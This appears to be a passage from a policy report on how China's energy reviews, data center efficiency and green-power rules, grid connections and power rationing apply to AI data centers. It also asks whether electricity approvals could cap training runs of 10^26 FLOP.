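The fines are small compared with a large data center's electricity bill. In 2023 the NDRC capped the fine for building or operating without approval at 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, and the new Guizhou and Inner Mongolia rules don't give an amount. At an illustrative price of 0.4 yuan per kWh, a 100 MW data center would spend 100,000 yuan on electricity in two and a half hours.

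Officials also have the much more serious power to order a company to halt construction or operation until it fixes the problem. If it can't or won't, they can ask the government to close the project permanently. The text applies this to "production projects," though, a term that fits a factory better than a data center. Officials can revoke an approval that a company obtained with false documents or by splitting one project into several.

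Xinjiang's draft would add an earlier obstacle. It would bar grid companies from connecting a project that has not passed its review, and banks from lending to it. Shanghai's draft would deny such a project a building permit.

A company that builds before getting permission can still come into compliance. Once officials accept that it has fixed the problems, they issue a certificate, and no new review is necessary. Xinjiang's draft would also require an operating site to shut down for an energy and carbon audit, and officials would not accept the company's other applications in the meantime. A developer in a hurry might still take that risk, especially if local officials wanted the project.

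### What officials learn from the file

By the end of a review, officials know where the data center is, who is building it, how much energy it is expected to use each year and where that energy will come from. They also have details of its main equipment, efficiency, metering and planned construction phases. From this information, they can calculate its expected average power and see whether it is large enough to matter to anyone worried about large training runs.

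The company building the site doesn't have to state in its application whether the site will train models or run them, estimate how many FLOP it will perform, or name its customers. That company may rent space to others, so the AI developer's name may not appear in the file. The equipment section covers the main energy-using equipment, but the rules don't specify whether a company must list each type of AI chip or can describe its servers, cooling and transformers in general terms.

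Officials might not learn of a later change of use either. A company must apply to amend its approval if its main product changes during construction, but a data center's main product is presumably computing, whether its servers are training a model or answering users' requests. A change in the equipment or the size of the site would be more likely to require an amendment.

For projects that the NDRC reviews, the province must also describe the industry's demand, its existing capacity and how similar companies are doing. If the NDRC added data centers to its key sectors, it would learn how busy existing data centers were, but not what they were computing.

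### Projects involving state secrets

Projects that involve state secrets don't need a separate energy report, and officials neither review them nor issue an approval. The 2023 rules contained the same exemption. The exemption has no size limit, so it could cover a 500 MW data center for the military. A commercial AI company can't claim it on its own, because an authority with the power to classify information has to decide that the project is secret. But the government could give the exemption to a company working on a classified project.

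Exempt projects may still leave some records of their energy use. Under Guizhou's rules, they send the investment authorities a statement of their expected energy use and emissions. Secret projects do not appear on the online platform that officials use to track other reviews, and Inner Mongolia excuses them even from the short declaration form that other exempt projects fill in. Under Shanghai's draft, a secret project above the usual threshold would have to estimate its energy use and emissions in its project approval documents, so the city would have the information, though the energy reviewers might not.

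This is a serious gap for anyone hoping to use the review to restrain AI training, because a government may classify the projects it most wants to pursue.

### Local approvals and the power to suspend them

Provinces review the large projects, and the NDRC has gradually let cities and counties review more of the smaller ones. From 2017, national rules had provincial agencies review projects using at least 5,000 tce a year. The NDRC doubled that threshold to 10,000 tce in 2023, and the provincial rules under Order No. 31 keep the higher figure. Beijing and Shanghai, which rank as provinces, plan to keep reviewing projects at the city level from 5,000 tce.

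Zhejiang's draft would delegate more by letting cities review projects of up to 50,000 tce on the province's behalf and send it copies of their decisions. That limit covers data centers with an average power of up to about 46 MW. Shaanxi gives its free trade zones the same approval powers as the province, except for "two-high" projects. Other provinces bar counties from reviewing "two-high" projects. Neither restriction is likely to affect data centers, so a free trade zone in Shaanxi could approve quite a large one.

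In some development zones, officials review the whole zone's energy plan in advance, and a company that wants to build there can sign a commitment to meet the zone's standards instead of going through an individual review. Projects that need provincial or NDRC approval still go through the full review. Zhejiang would limit the arrangement to zones whose main industries are not energy-intensive and whose managers have enough capacity to supervise them.

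Delegation creates a conflict of interest, because a city or county that worked to attract a data center may also review it. It also gives companies a reason to split a project into smaller ones that local officials can approve. All the rules forbid this, but phased construction is a gray area. Guizhou requires a company's energy report to describe every phase of a project. Under Xinjiang's draft, phases that won't start within two years could have separate reports and reviews, so officials might assess only part of a gigawatt campus at a time.

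Higher levels of government can intervene when local ones fall behind. The NDRC may stop accepting applications from a province that lags badly on its energy-saving and carbon targets, for as long as the NDRC decides. Provinces can do the same to their cities. They can also take away a locality's power to review projects if it is behind on its targets, lacks qualified staff or does poor work. Projects there can still go ahead if a higher authority approves them.

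The suspension of applications is the stronger measure. The NDRC's 2021 approval freeze covered only two-high projects in certain cities. The text of the new power has no such limit, so a suspension could stop new data centers. It would be a blunt way to restrict AI because it would also hold up unrelated factories, and it would depend on the province missing its targets. It would not stop projects that officials had already approved, and their developers would still have up to two years from approval to start building.

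## What efficiency and green-power rules apply to data centers in the national hubs?

To get energy approval, a data center in a national hub must have a PUE of no more than 1.2 and get more than 80% of its electricity from renewable sources. Outside the hubs, the PUE limit for large new sites is slightly looser, and some cities add their own rules. These standards influence where companies build and what cooling and power equipment they install. They don't limit how much computing a site does, and the PUE limit can even increase it.

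### Why the government steers data centers west

The eight hubs contain ten data center clusters. Four hubs serve populous regions: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao area, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four are in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. Uptime Institute's *China* (2025) explains that land and power are expensive in the east, while renewable power is easier to get in the west.

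Operators keep servers for web pages and chatbots near large cities because users notice delays. A training run doesn't have to respond to users, so a company can put it a thousand kilometers away. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) accordingly favored the western hubs for AI computing centers, along with places that already had a strong AI industry.

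Companies have a financial reason to go along with this. Wang Chaoyang, who runs Alibaba Cloud's data centers, expects training to take place at large western bases and inference in the east to be arranged according to local conditions. China Policy's *the AI+ energy action plan* also reports Wang's estimate that a 1 GW data center can save about 5 billion yuan a year by locating in a low-price region instead of on the developed coast. If the data center ran at full power all year, that would imply a price gap of 0.57 yuan per kWh, probably near the top of the range.

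The 2024 *Special Action Plan* hardened the policy, describing the siting rules as a "rigid constraint" and giving the hub clusters priority for new large data centers. The hubs were supposed to receive at least 60% of all new computing capacity by the end of 2025. Provinces are also to speed up energy reviews and secure power for AI computing centers that belong to the national AI program.

If the policy works, most large training runs will end up in about ten known places, which would make them easier to monitor. But developers have overbuilt in some of those places. Yue Hao, an engineer at a State Grid subsidiary cited by China Policy, reports that data centers in the northwest reach only 30% of their planned load by their fifth year. A company could install AI servers in a half-empty building that already has energy approval and a grid connection, so limits on new projects would not necessarily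 stop it.

### The PUE limits

The government published the *Special Action Plan* on July 23, 2024, according to Xinhua's *China sets green targets for data centers* (2024). Its numerical PUE targets were all due by the end of 2025. The national average was to fall below 1.5, new and expanded large data centers had to reach 1.25, and projects in the hubs could not exceed 1.2.

The national target was easy to meet, since the average PUE had already fallen to 1.48 more than six months before the plan came out. The limits for new sites were tighter than earlier ones. According to *Data Centers Turn "Green"*, a Chinese news article, the previous limit of 1.3 for new large sites came from a July 2021 MIIT plan. When the government approved the hubs in 2022, it set limits of 1.25 for the eastern clusters and 1.2 for the western ones, so the 2024 plan extended the western limit to the east. Some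 English-language summaries, including Uptime Institute's, still give 1.3 for large sites and 1.25 for hubs.

| Rule | Data centers covered | PUE limit |
|---|---|---|
| MIIT plan of 2021, for the end of 2023 | New large sites | Below 1.3 |
| Hub approvals of 2022 | Eastern clusters | 1.25 |
| Hub approvals of 2022 | Western clusters | 1.2 |
| *Special Action Plan*, for the end of 2025 | National average | Below 1.5 |
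| *Special Action Plan*, for the end of 2025 | New and expanded large sites | 1.25 |
| *Special Action Plan*, for the end of 2025 | Projects in national hubs | 1.2 |
| Beijing city plan, for 2027 | Existing sites using at least 5 GWh a year | 1.35 |

Chinese regulators define a large data center as one with at least 3,000 standard racks of 2.5 kW each, or 7.5 MW of computing equipment. A very large one has at least 10,000 racks, or 25 MW. Any data center big enough for a major training run is far above both thresholds. The hub limit has no size threshold.

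The same limit is harder to meet in warmer hubs. Uptime Institute describes a cluster in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, where the average temperature is about 6°C and operators cool their servers mostly with outside air. A site near Guangzhou has to run chillers for much of the year. A uniform limit of 1.2 therefore gives companies another reason to build in the north and west.

The 2025 deadline has passed, and the plan sets no number for 2030, only the goal of reaching an "internationally advanced" level. Officials reviewing new projects probably still apply the limits of 1.25 and 1.2, since the plan tells them to be strict about efficiency and encourages provinces to go further.

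### Surcharges and caps in the cities

The *Special Action Plan* proposed tiered electricity prices that would charge inefficient data centers more the further they fall short. It only called for officials to "study" the idea, but Beijing already had a surcharge. Under rules the city adopted in 2021, a data center with a PUE above 1.4 pays an extra 0.2 yuan per kWh, or 0.5 yuan if its PUE is above 1.8.

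These amounts are much larger than the fines for building without approval. A site with 10 MW of computing equipment and a PUE of 1.5 draws 15 MW and uses about 131 GWh a year. The 0.2 yuan surcharge would cost it 26 million yuan annually, on top of a bill of about 53 million at the illustrative price of 0.4 yuan. If the owner improved the cooling and cut the PUE to 1.2, the surcharge would disappear and the bill would fall by another 10 million yuan, with no change in the amount of computing.

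Under Beijing's *Work Plan for Optimizing Existing Data Centers*, the city gives priority to monitoring sites with a PUE above 1.35 and pays owners up to 1,200 yuan for each ton of coal equivalent a retrofit saves. Owners can instead get support for converting an old data center into an AI computing center, which is one of the plan's stated aims, so the efficiency policy helps create AI computing capacity.

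Shanghai has come closer to limiting the quantity of computing. The city's data center guidelines for the five years to 2025 set a principle of meeting only necessary demand with the smallest possible total. City officials seem to have interpreted necessary demand broadly, because the city now has more than a hundred sites with over 800 standard racks, including AI centers run by Tencent and SenseTime.

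The *Special Action Plan* also encourages a stricter rule, under which provinces make developers offset a new data center's energy use by closing inefficient ones that used at least as much. A province that applied this rule to every project would cap its data centers' total energy use, so computing could grow only through more efficient equipment. The rapid growth in the hubs' electricity use suggests that provinces don't apply it to every project.

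### Why a PUE limit doesn't limit computing

Suppose two data centers each draw 12 MW, of which 10 MW reaches the computing equipment and 2 MW goes to cooling, power conversion and lighting. Both have a PUE of 1.2 (12 divided by 10). If one trains an AI model and the other serves video, an official who has only their PUE can't tell which is which.

The official couldn't tell how much computing they do either. If the owner of the training site replaced every server with one that performed three times as many operations per kilowatt-hour and kept total power at 10 MW, the site's PUE would still be 1.2. China has separate rules for the efficiency of servers and chips.

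A tighter PUE limit also gives a site with a fixed power supply more room for computing:

power for computing = power from the grid ÷ PUE

| PUE | Power from the grid | Power left for computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 MW | 8 MW |
| 1.2 | 12 MW | 10 MW |
| 1.04 | 12 MW | 11.5 MW |

Requiring a site to cut its power usage effectiveness (PUE) from 1.5 to 1.2 therefore lets it run 25% more computing equipment on the same connection. The same is true if the limit is the annual energy use that officials approved. This is good energy policy, since the country gets more computing from the same electricity, but it makes it harder to cap computing by limiting electricity.

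A PUE limit could still stop a project that can't meet it, but training clusters are unlikely to have that problem. Some of a data center's overhead is roughly constant, so PUE tends to improve when the servers are busy, and training keeps them busy for weeks. Inspectors would more often find a poor PUE at an old, half-empty site.

### The 80% green-power rule

Under the *Special Action Plan*, new data centers in the hubs had to get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources by the end of 2025. China Policy reports that the requirement was 50% in 2021.

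A company can get green power by building a dedicated line from a wind or solar farm, signing a contract with a renewable generator through the electricity market, or buying green certificates separately from the power. Each certificate represents 1,000 kWh of renewable generation. Since 2025, according to Uptime Institute, certificates have been the only official proof of renewable energy use, so a company has to hold enough of them whichever way it buys. A site that draws a steady 100 MW would need about 701,000 certificates a year to reach 80% green power.

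Zhongjin Data's computing base in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, is a showcase for the policy, but it still can't reach 80% green power with its own supply. China Policy reports that a dedicated 300 MW wind, solar and storage station covers around 40% of the base's designed use of 2.1 TWh a year. On average, the base would draw 240 MW, while 300 MW of wind and solar capacity delivers only about 96 MW because wind and sunlight vary. Zhongjin buys green power on the market to fill part of the gap and relies on the public grid for the rest.

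So far the hubs seem to be meeting the rule. According to Liao, the NEA said in May 2026 that new data centers in Horinger and in Qingyang, Gansu, already got more than 80% of their electricity from green sources. The agency didn't give figures for the other clusters.

A shortage of green certificates seems unlikely to hold back AI training. Traders in China exchanged 930 million of them in 2025, representing 930 TWh, while covering 80% of the electricity used by all the country's computing centers that year would have taken about 136 million. Actual green electricity is harder to trade between provinces because, according to Ye, long-distance transmission is expensive and the output of wind and solar farms varies. These obstacles matter more under the June 2026 accounting guidelines, which tie certificates to real flows of electricity. Even so, the rule requires a share of green power rather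 than a fixed amount, so a company that doubles the size of its cluster can comply by doubling its purchases. The plan sets no penalty for a site that falls short.

### MIIT's inspections

Since 2021, MIIT has organized inspections of large data centers, which let officials check PUE after a site opens. Under its notice for the 2023 inspections, provincial inspectors were to calculate each site's measured PUE and check that it had the right meters. They also had to inspect every site in the first three batches of "national green data centers," an official award that 153 data centers had received. MIIT treated data centers separately from the 17 industries, such as steel and cement, that provinces had to inspect in full within three years.

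In May 2026 MIIT put "computing facilities" on the main list, alongside steel, cement, oil refining, aluminum and nine other industries. China Electronics News (2026) reports that provinces should in principle inspect all companies in these industries during 2026 and 2027, reinspect those that broke the rules in 2025, and publish violators' names. Dialogue Earth's *China calls for supervision of energy use and emissions in AI infrastructure* (2026) cites a Beijing News analysis that the listing made AI's energy use a national strategic concern. That probably overstates the change, because Shanghai's inspection order for 2025 had already grouped data centers with steel and cement. The more practical change is the goal of inspecting every site within two years.

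Shanghai's 2026 notice, for example, names 17 computing facilities for the main inspections, including a Tencent AI center and an Alibaba site, on the same list as the steelmaker Baosteel. Another 94 sites with more than 800 standard racks, or about 2 MW of equipment, only have to report on themselves, and officials use those reports to decide which sites to visit.

Existing data centers face looser efficiency rules than new ones. Inspectors apply a mandatory national standard whose weakest passing grade is a PUE of 1.5, so an existing data center at 1.45 can pass even though officials should refuse a new one with the same PUE.

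Provinces must send MIIT their results each year, but the ministry's notices don't give the number of data centers that failed. Under MIIT's 2024 inspection handbook, a site that uses energy unreasonably first receives a written recommendation. Companies that don't correct violations face penalties under energy law. In 2023, MIIT also encouraged provinces to enter the results in the social credit system, which records whether companies obey regulations.

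The most useful part of the inspection for monitoring AI is a form in the handbook that companies fill in about themselves. Companies report what the data center's servers do, and the suggested answers include "AI training" and "AI inference". They also report the number of servers, the shares that use ordinary processors and AI-type processors (GPUs), and the computing equipment's monthly electricity use. Energy conservation reviews don't give officials this information as directly. If provinces do inspect every large site by the end of 2027, MIIT could compile a national list of data centers that companies report using to train AI models.

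The answers depend on the company's honesty and knowledge. An operator that rents out racks may not know what its tenants are running. "Mixed" is another suggested answer. Inspectors check the meters and electricity records in detail, but the handbook has no procedure for verifying what the servers compute. The form covers a past year. The February 2024 handbook uses 2023 as its example, so a training run from early 2023 would have appeared in the file about a year later.

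## Who decides on grid connections, and can power be reduced or cut later?

The local grid company arranges a data center's electricity connection under NDRC rules. It can make a company wait if the grid lacks capacity or the government restricts that kind of project, but it has no general right to turn customers away. After a data center opens, provincial authorities can order it to use less power during a shortage. Data centers also made some large reductions in 2026, but in trials they had agreed to join.

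### From application to switch-on

A company can't choose which supplier connects it to the grid, because China's *Measures for Dividing and Managing Power Supply Areas* give one supplier in each area the exclusive right to serve customers there. The NDRC's *Power Supply Business Rules*, in force since June 2024, set out the connection procedure for large customers.

| Step | What happens | When the grid company can refuse or delay |
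|---|---|---|
| Application | The company submits proof of identity, its title to the site, the project's approval documents and a list of electrical equipment | The grid lacks capacity even after moving load to other lines, or government rules restrict the project |
| Supply plan | The grid company proposes how to supply the site within 10 working days, or 20 if the site needs two separate sources | It can miss the deadline if it explains why |
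| Design | The company designs its own substation. The grid company reviews designs from "important" users within three working days | An important user builds without an approved design |
| Final inspection | The grid company checks equipment that could affect the public grid, within three working days | The equipment fails, or the site draws too much current for the power it uses |
| Contract and switch-on | The two sides sign a supply contract, and the grid company installs the meter within three working days of agreeing a date | The two sides have no contract |

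"Important" users are those for whom an outage could do serious harm, which probably includes some data centers. A supply plan lapses if the company doesn't start building its electrical works within a year, unless the grid company extends the plan.

The rules don't list the approvals a project needs when it applies, so they don't clearly require the grid company to check for an energy conservation approval. Xinjiang's draft rules on energy reviews would close that gap.

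The clause on restricted projects gives the government an easy way to delay new AI data centers. If the NDRC restricted large training sites, grid companies could postpone their applications under existing rules, which set no time limit on the delay. Policy currently favors such sites, and a grid company is unlikely to obstruct one on its own initiative. It must serve customers without discrimination, and State Grid's internal connection rules require staff to compete for good customers.

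The supply contract limits how much power a site can draw at any moment, while an energy approval covers a whole year. A company that secretly adds equipment beyond its contracted capacity has to remove it, pay the capacity charges it avoided and pay a penalty of up to three times that amount. At an illustrative charge of 30 yuan per kW per month, 50 MW of unauthorized capacity could cost 6 million yuan a month in avoided charges and penalties. The electricity used that month would cost about 15 million yuan at 0.4 yuan per kWh, so a rich company might accept the penalty. But if the company refuses to remove the equipment, the grid company can cut off its power after three to seven days' notice.

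The grid company can also cut off customers for unpaid bills, electricity theft, reselling power without permission or disturbing the grid. AI training could disturb the grid because thousands of chips speed up and idle together, which China Policy says causes sharp swings in demand. A company that fails to smooth out these swings can lose its supply.

None of these grounds depends on what the servers are computing. However, when national law or policy changes the main terms of a supply contract, both sides have to follow the new policy. A national limit on the power available for AI training could therefore override data centers' existing contracts.

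### The wait for a substation

The official deadlines for plans, reviews and inspections add up to about six weeks, but the grid company may need years to build a new substation. Wang Zesen, the State Grid engineer, told Yicai Global that connecting to a substation at 220 kilovolts (kV) or above takes three to five years "even in the fastest case." He estimates that developers can build a computing center in around eight months, according to China Policy. If work on the center and its grid connection started on the same day, the center could be finished 28 to 52 months before it has its full power supply.

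Large sites need high-voltage connections because the power a line can carry rises with its voltage:

power = 1.73 × voltage × current × power factor

A 110 kV circuit carries about 108 MW and a 220 kV circuit about 217 MW, assuming an illustrative current of 600 amperes and a power factor (the share of the current that does useful work) of 0.95. A company that wants enough backup to carry its whole load needs twice as many circuits.

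Because of the delay, the developer of a very large site has to approach the grid company long before installing any chips, when officials can still influence the site's location and size. Planners and grid companies also decide which substations to build. If they leave a new one out of a city's grid plan, a company may be unable to open a very large AI site there for years, even if nobody formally refuses the project.

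Grid companies must build enough capacity to meet local demand, and some build it in advance. In Shaoguan, Guangdong's main area for computing, the grid company spent more than 650 million yuan on three substations while developers were putting up the data centers. Wang Yibo, Xu and Liu (2026) report that the substations support 22 major computing projects. A developer can also avoid the wait by moving into one of the northwest's half-empty data centers. Once a substation is running, planners can no longer use the wait to influence the sites it supplies.

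### Who loses power in a shortage

The NDRC's *Measures for Electricity Load Management* (2023) distinguish voluntary reductions from compulsory ones. In "demand response," customers sign agreements to adjust their electricity use, usually in return for payment. "Orderly power use" is the official term for rationing, in which the government orders particular customers to cut back.

Officials are supposed to ration power only if supply still falls short after they have raised generation, bought power on the market and used voluntary reductions. Each province's power authority draws up an annual rationing plan with the grid company, and the provincial government must agree to it. Cities and counties then assign cuts to named customers. The plan must cover at least 30% of the area's record peak load, in six steps of 5% each. In a shortage, the provincial authority starts the plan after informing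 the provincial government, and the grid company carries it out. Except in emergencies, customers get at least a day's notice.

The national measures don't mention data centers. They protect households, hospitals, telecoms, financial institutions, military companies and "national key projects," so officials could protect many data centers under one of these categories. Officials are supposed to focus cuts on inefficient heavy industry, decorative lighting and illegally built projects. A data center without its energy conservation approval would be an obvious target for cuts.

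The measures also bar officials from rationing power indiscriminately in the name of energy-saving targets, as several provinces did in 2021. This removes one way an energy target could lead to power cuts. Because the ban covers only indiscriminate cuts, it might not protect a particular industry from targeted ones, but officials would still need a shortage to justify rationing.

Shanghai's rationing plan for summer 2025 gives a detailed order of cuts. Each level includes all the cuts in the levels above it.

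| Expected shortage | Customers added at this level | Size of each customer's cut | Compensation per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.1 GW | Commercial and industrial users, including the steelmaker Baosteel, which move some use to other hours | Usually 10% to 30% | 0.3 yuan |
| Up to 4.2 GW | Commercial and industrial users with loads of at least 4 MW | Up to 50% | 0.3 yuan |
| Up to 6.3 GW | Users with loads of 0.7 to 4 MW | Up to 50% | 0.3 yuan |
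| Up to 8.4 GW | Smaller users | Up to 50% | 0.3 yuan |
| Up to 10.5 GW | Commercial users, which close for at least two days | Everything except essential loads | None |
| Up to 12.6 GW | Industrial users, which close for at least two days | Everything except essential loads | None |

Based on size alone, a 100 MW data center would face cuts by the second level. But the plan mentions data centers only as part of the city's "virtual power plant," which combines many customers' batteries, cooling equipment and other flexible loads so the grid company can call on them together. The plan also gives priority to "strategic emerging industries," which probably include AI. Officials would therefore probably spare most AI data centers until the shortage became severe.

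Shanghai had arranged enough voluntary reductions in electricity use to make rationing unlikely. The city forecast a shortage of up to 1.7 GW in extreme heat and had prepared 1 GW of reductions through its virtual power plant and 1.1 GW through other demand response.

With a day's notice, a company could save a training run's progress, pause it and resume later. Cuts at the first four levels generally last no more than 24 hours, so they would delay the run without ruining it. An unexpected fault can do more damage. According to China Policy, Yue Hao of State Grid warns that a voltage dip lasting milliseconds can corrupt a model's parameters, the numbers it learns during training.

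### Remote control of large users

Grid companies are installing control devices at large customers' sites to make these cuts easier to enforce. Under the 2023 measures, they are to gradually extend their load management system to every customer connected at 6 kV or above, which would include any data center big enough for a major training run. The devices record a customer's load and can reduce it. The grid company pays for the devices and software, and the customer pays for changes to its own switches. Customers may not tamper with the wiring or connect the devices to loads needed to prevent injury or serious damage, such as emergency equipment.

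In a rationing order, the grid company normally tells the customer how much power to cut, and the customer chooses which equipment to turn off and does the switching itself. If the customer ignores the order or doesn't cut enough, the authorities tell it to comply, and the grid company can then reduce the customer's load remotely. In serious cases that could threaten the grid, the company can report to the government and then cut off the customer.

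During the first stage, an operator could protect a training run by turning off other servers. The grid company limits the site's total power, so it cannot choose which computing jobs continue. It would have to cut power deeply to stop a training run that the operator wanted to finish.

In a sudden emergency, Shanghai can use the devices to cut demand by up to 3.7 GW, about 9% of the peak it forecast for a normal summer. A draft notice from Jiangsu's planners would let large industrial users choose between direct control by the grid and control by their own trained staff. Either way, they would have to connect to the load management system so that the grid company could monitor them.

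### The 2026 trials

In July 2026, State Grid's Shanghai subsidiary tested how far data centers could reduce their demand. Wang Qing and Li Ziyi (2026) report in the trade newspaper China Energy News that 16 data centers cut up to 97.8 MW within two hours. According to Xinmin (2026), Shanghai's more than 160 data centers used 3% of the city's electricity in 2025. If the city used roughly 200 TWh that year, its data centers averaged about 700 MW, and a 97.8 MW cut would be around 14% of that.

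Alice Li (2026), in *Shanghai’s computing-grid coordination marks a national first*, compares the size of the reduction to switching off almost 140,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but the operators didn't switch off that many. Thirteen sites adjusted flexible equipment, including servers, air conditioning, cold-storage tanks and batteries. Three switched to diesel generators, and one moved computing work elsewhere. Running on diesel or batteries reduces the power a site takes from the grid without reducing its computing.

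In August, 11 computing centers in northern Hebei freed more than 100 MW, an average of about 9 MW each, in about 10 minutes during an evening peak. Yicai Global quotes Ding Cong, an engineer at a Shanghai telecoms design institute, who called it China's first coordinated adjustment of computing and electricity on that scale. As in Shanghai, freeing 100 MW on the grid doesn't necessarily mean cutting 100 MW of computing.

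In a Wuhan project in September, two data centers connected 15 MW of flexible demand to Hubei's virtual power plant and made a market deal. The 15 MW is the amount they offered to adjust, so it isn't directly comparable to the cuts in Shanghai and Hebei.

All three projects depended on the operators' cooperation. The Shanghai data centers included sites run by Alibaba, China Telecom and the data center company GDS. A manager at one of the city's computing companies told Wang and Li that the company had earned subsidies for reducing demand on hot days and could now save money by responding to electricity prices. This evidence doesn't show how quickly a company would comply with an order to stop valuable work.

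Some of the best evidence that computing can be flexible comes from inference, which an operator can redirect one request at a time. In a three-day price experiment, State Grid and China Telecom moved more than 280,000 requests among Shanghai, Anhui and Xinjiang and cut the electricity cost of the computing by about 31%. A large training run is harder to move because it keeps thousands of chips working together, but operators can often delay it. Zhongjin Data's base in Ulanqab runs AI training around midday, when solar output peaks. According to China Policy, more than 30% of the base's capacity is flexible.

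Most operators have little reason to go that far. Yue says most flexibility projects are still experiments because the income rarely covers the risk to computing. Liu Zhi, an energy researcher at Tsinghua University, adds that energy teams inside large technology companies lack the authority to move computing work. Higher payments or compulsory orders could change this, but the trials tested neither.

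### Direct connections to wind and solar farms

A company can reduce its dependence on the grid company by building a direct green-power connection, a private line from a wind or solar farm. A 2025 notice from the NDRC and NEA set national rules for lines serving one customer. On May 20, 2026, the two agencies extended the policy to lines serving several companies, according to the English text in gmt8press' *Two departments* (2026). Caixin's *China Expands Policy Allowing Renewables to Supply Multiple Users Directly* (2026) explains that this should help western regions use wind and solar power that now goes to waste. In June, Pan and Baptista (2026) reported that the government's energy plan for 2026–2030 supports direct connections for data centers.

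The policy could suit AI companies waiting for a substation. Inner Mongolia's rules for multi-user projects, issued in September 2026, give priority to computing facilities. A company that has applied for a grid connection can switch to a direct connection if the grid company hasn't started building. Existing and new data centers in the Horinger cluster can also share a private supply with other users.

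The grid company keeps a lot of control over most direct connections. National rules require a project that stays on the public grid to get at least 30% of its annual electricity from its own generators, and at least 35% by 2030. At the 30% minimum, a data center drawing a steady 100 MW would need about 263 GWh a year from its own supply and could take the other 613 GWh through the public grid. In Inner Mongolia, the grid company meters each generator and customer inside the project. Its dispatchers, the staff who balance supply and demand, manage the project's generators. The project has to connect to the load management system or the dispatch system.

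Zhongjin Data's own 300 MW station covers about 40% of its Ulanqab base's designed demand, well above the 30% minimum. If the grid company cut off the base when it was fully occupied, the station could keep only about 40% of it running on average. Output would fall much lower on a calm night, and the operator would have to shut down most of the servers once the batteries ran out.

To run the whole base without the grid, Zhongjin would need about 750 MW of similar wind and solar capacity, plus about 5.8 GWh of storage to supply the base's average 240 MW through a single day without wind or sun. That much storage is more than 1% of China's battery and other new-type storage. Wang Yongzhen of the Beijing Institute of Technology notes that even ordinary direct connections cost more per kWh than power from the grid or through a purchase contract.

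Diesel generators can cover a short power cut but are a poor way to escape a long one. At roughly 0.25 liters per kWh, a 100 MW site would burn about 600,000 liters a day. Operators would need constant deliveries, which the authorities could easily notice and stop.

A company could still build an off-grid site, which the national rules allow if it has no electrical connection to the public grid. The grid company couldn't cut that site's power. But the developer would need official approval, and Inner Mongolia also requires a supporting opinion from the provincial grid company, even for off-grid projects. A company that connected its own generators to a grid-supplied site without permission would have to disconnect them and pay 500 yuan per kW, or 150 million yuan for a 300 MW station.

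## Could electricity approval cap a large training run?

Chinese officials could use electricity approvals to slow a very large training run, but they would struggle to rule one out. To keep a single data center from performing 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) in a year, they would have to limit it to about 15 MW, which many traditional data centers draw without training any AI models.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, estimates that the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025. If current trends continue, Epoch AI expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

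### Four kinds of cap

Officials could refuse a new site, limit the power a site draws, limit the energy it uses in a year, or cut its supply during a run.

| Cap | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a new site | Growth in the number and size of data centers | Everything companies have already built |
| Limiting a site's power | How fast the site can compute | How long it computes |
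| Limiting a site's yearly energy | How much it can compute in a year on given chips | How the company divides that computing among jobs |
| Cutting supply during a run | Progress while the cut lasts | Resuming the run from saved progress |

Refusing electricity approval for new data centers does not limit capacity that already exists. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 GW of existing data centers in China, plus about 20 GW of projects with delivery dates and another 30 GW that companies have announced. A run of 10^26 FLOP could use about 0.2% of the existing 24 GW, as calculated below.

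The yearly energy limit comes closest to a limit on FLOP because both are totals. But it applies to all of a site's work combined and resets each year.

Cutting the power supply is the only electricity control that affects a training run already under way. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares ways of enforcing international AI agreements and treats complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, since an operator can cut power to every chip in a facility from one point. Cutting power also stops everything else on the site, and officials have to know that the run is happening.

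### The electricity a run needs

With chip efficiency measured per joule, the energy for a run is:

energy = (FLOP ÷ FLOP per joule achieved) × PUE

Suppose a company wants to do a 10^26 FLOP training run on chips that each achieve 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of server and network power, and the site's PUE is 1.2, the highest the hub limit allows. A joule is one watt for one second, and a kWh is 3.6 million joules.

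FLOP per joule: 3.5 × 10^14 ÷ 1,400 W = 2.5 × 10^11

Energy for the computing: 10^26 ÷ (2.5 × 10^11) = 4 × 10^14 J, or 111 GWh

Energy for the whole site: 111 GWh × 1.2 = 133 GWh

Average power over 100 days: 133 GWh ÷ 2,400 h = about 56 MW

The company would need about 33,000 chips. If the site drew 56 MW all year, it would use about 487 GWh, or roughly 60,000 tce by heat content. Provincial officials would therefore review the project, but its energy use would be far below the NDRC's threshold of 500,000 tce, even with the larger conversion factor.

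The word "achieved" in the formula matters because chips rarely reach their advertised speed in training. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in a common training format, according to *It's All Training* (2026), so the example assumes about 35% of peak. *Dion3* (2026) treats 40% as typical for large models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. *It's All Training* assumes 20% for its own, much smaller project. If the power draw stayed the same, the example run would need about 118 GWh at 40% of peak and 236 GWh at 20%. An official converting a FLOP limit into an energy limit could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

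Chinese chips generally need more electricity for the same work. If they used 40% more per operation, the run would take 187 GWh, or about 78 MW for 100 days. A site drawing that much all year would use about 84,000 tce, so the same provincial officials would review it.

The energy penalty for using Chinese chips may be larger than 40%. Wccftech relays a Financial Times report that Chinese chips are 30% to 50% less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip sold in China. Taken literally, that means they use 43% to 100% more energy per operation. Asia Business Daily puts Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 60% of the H100's computing per watt, which would raise the example run's electricity use to 222 GWh. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system is about 2.3 times less efficient than Nvidia's GB200 system, which uses newer chips than the H100.

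Less efficient domestic chips make an electricity limit somewhat tighter, but perhaps not yet for the largest training runs. In an analysis of Chinese job postings, Epoch AI guesses that Chinese labs often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models. Pre-training is the main training stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

### What Chinese developers have actually used

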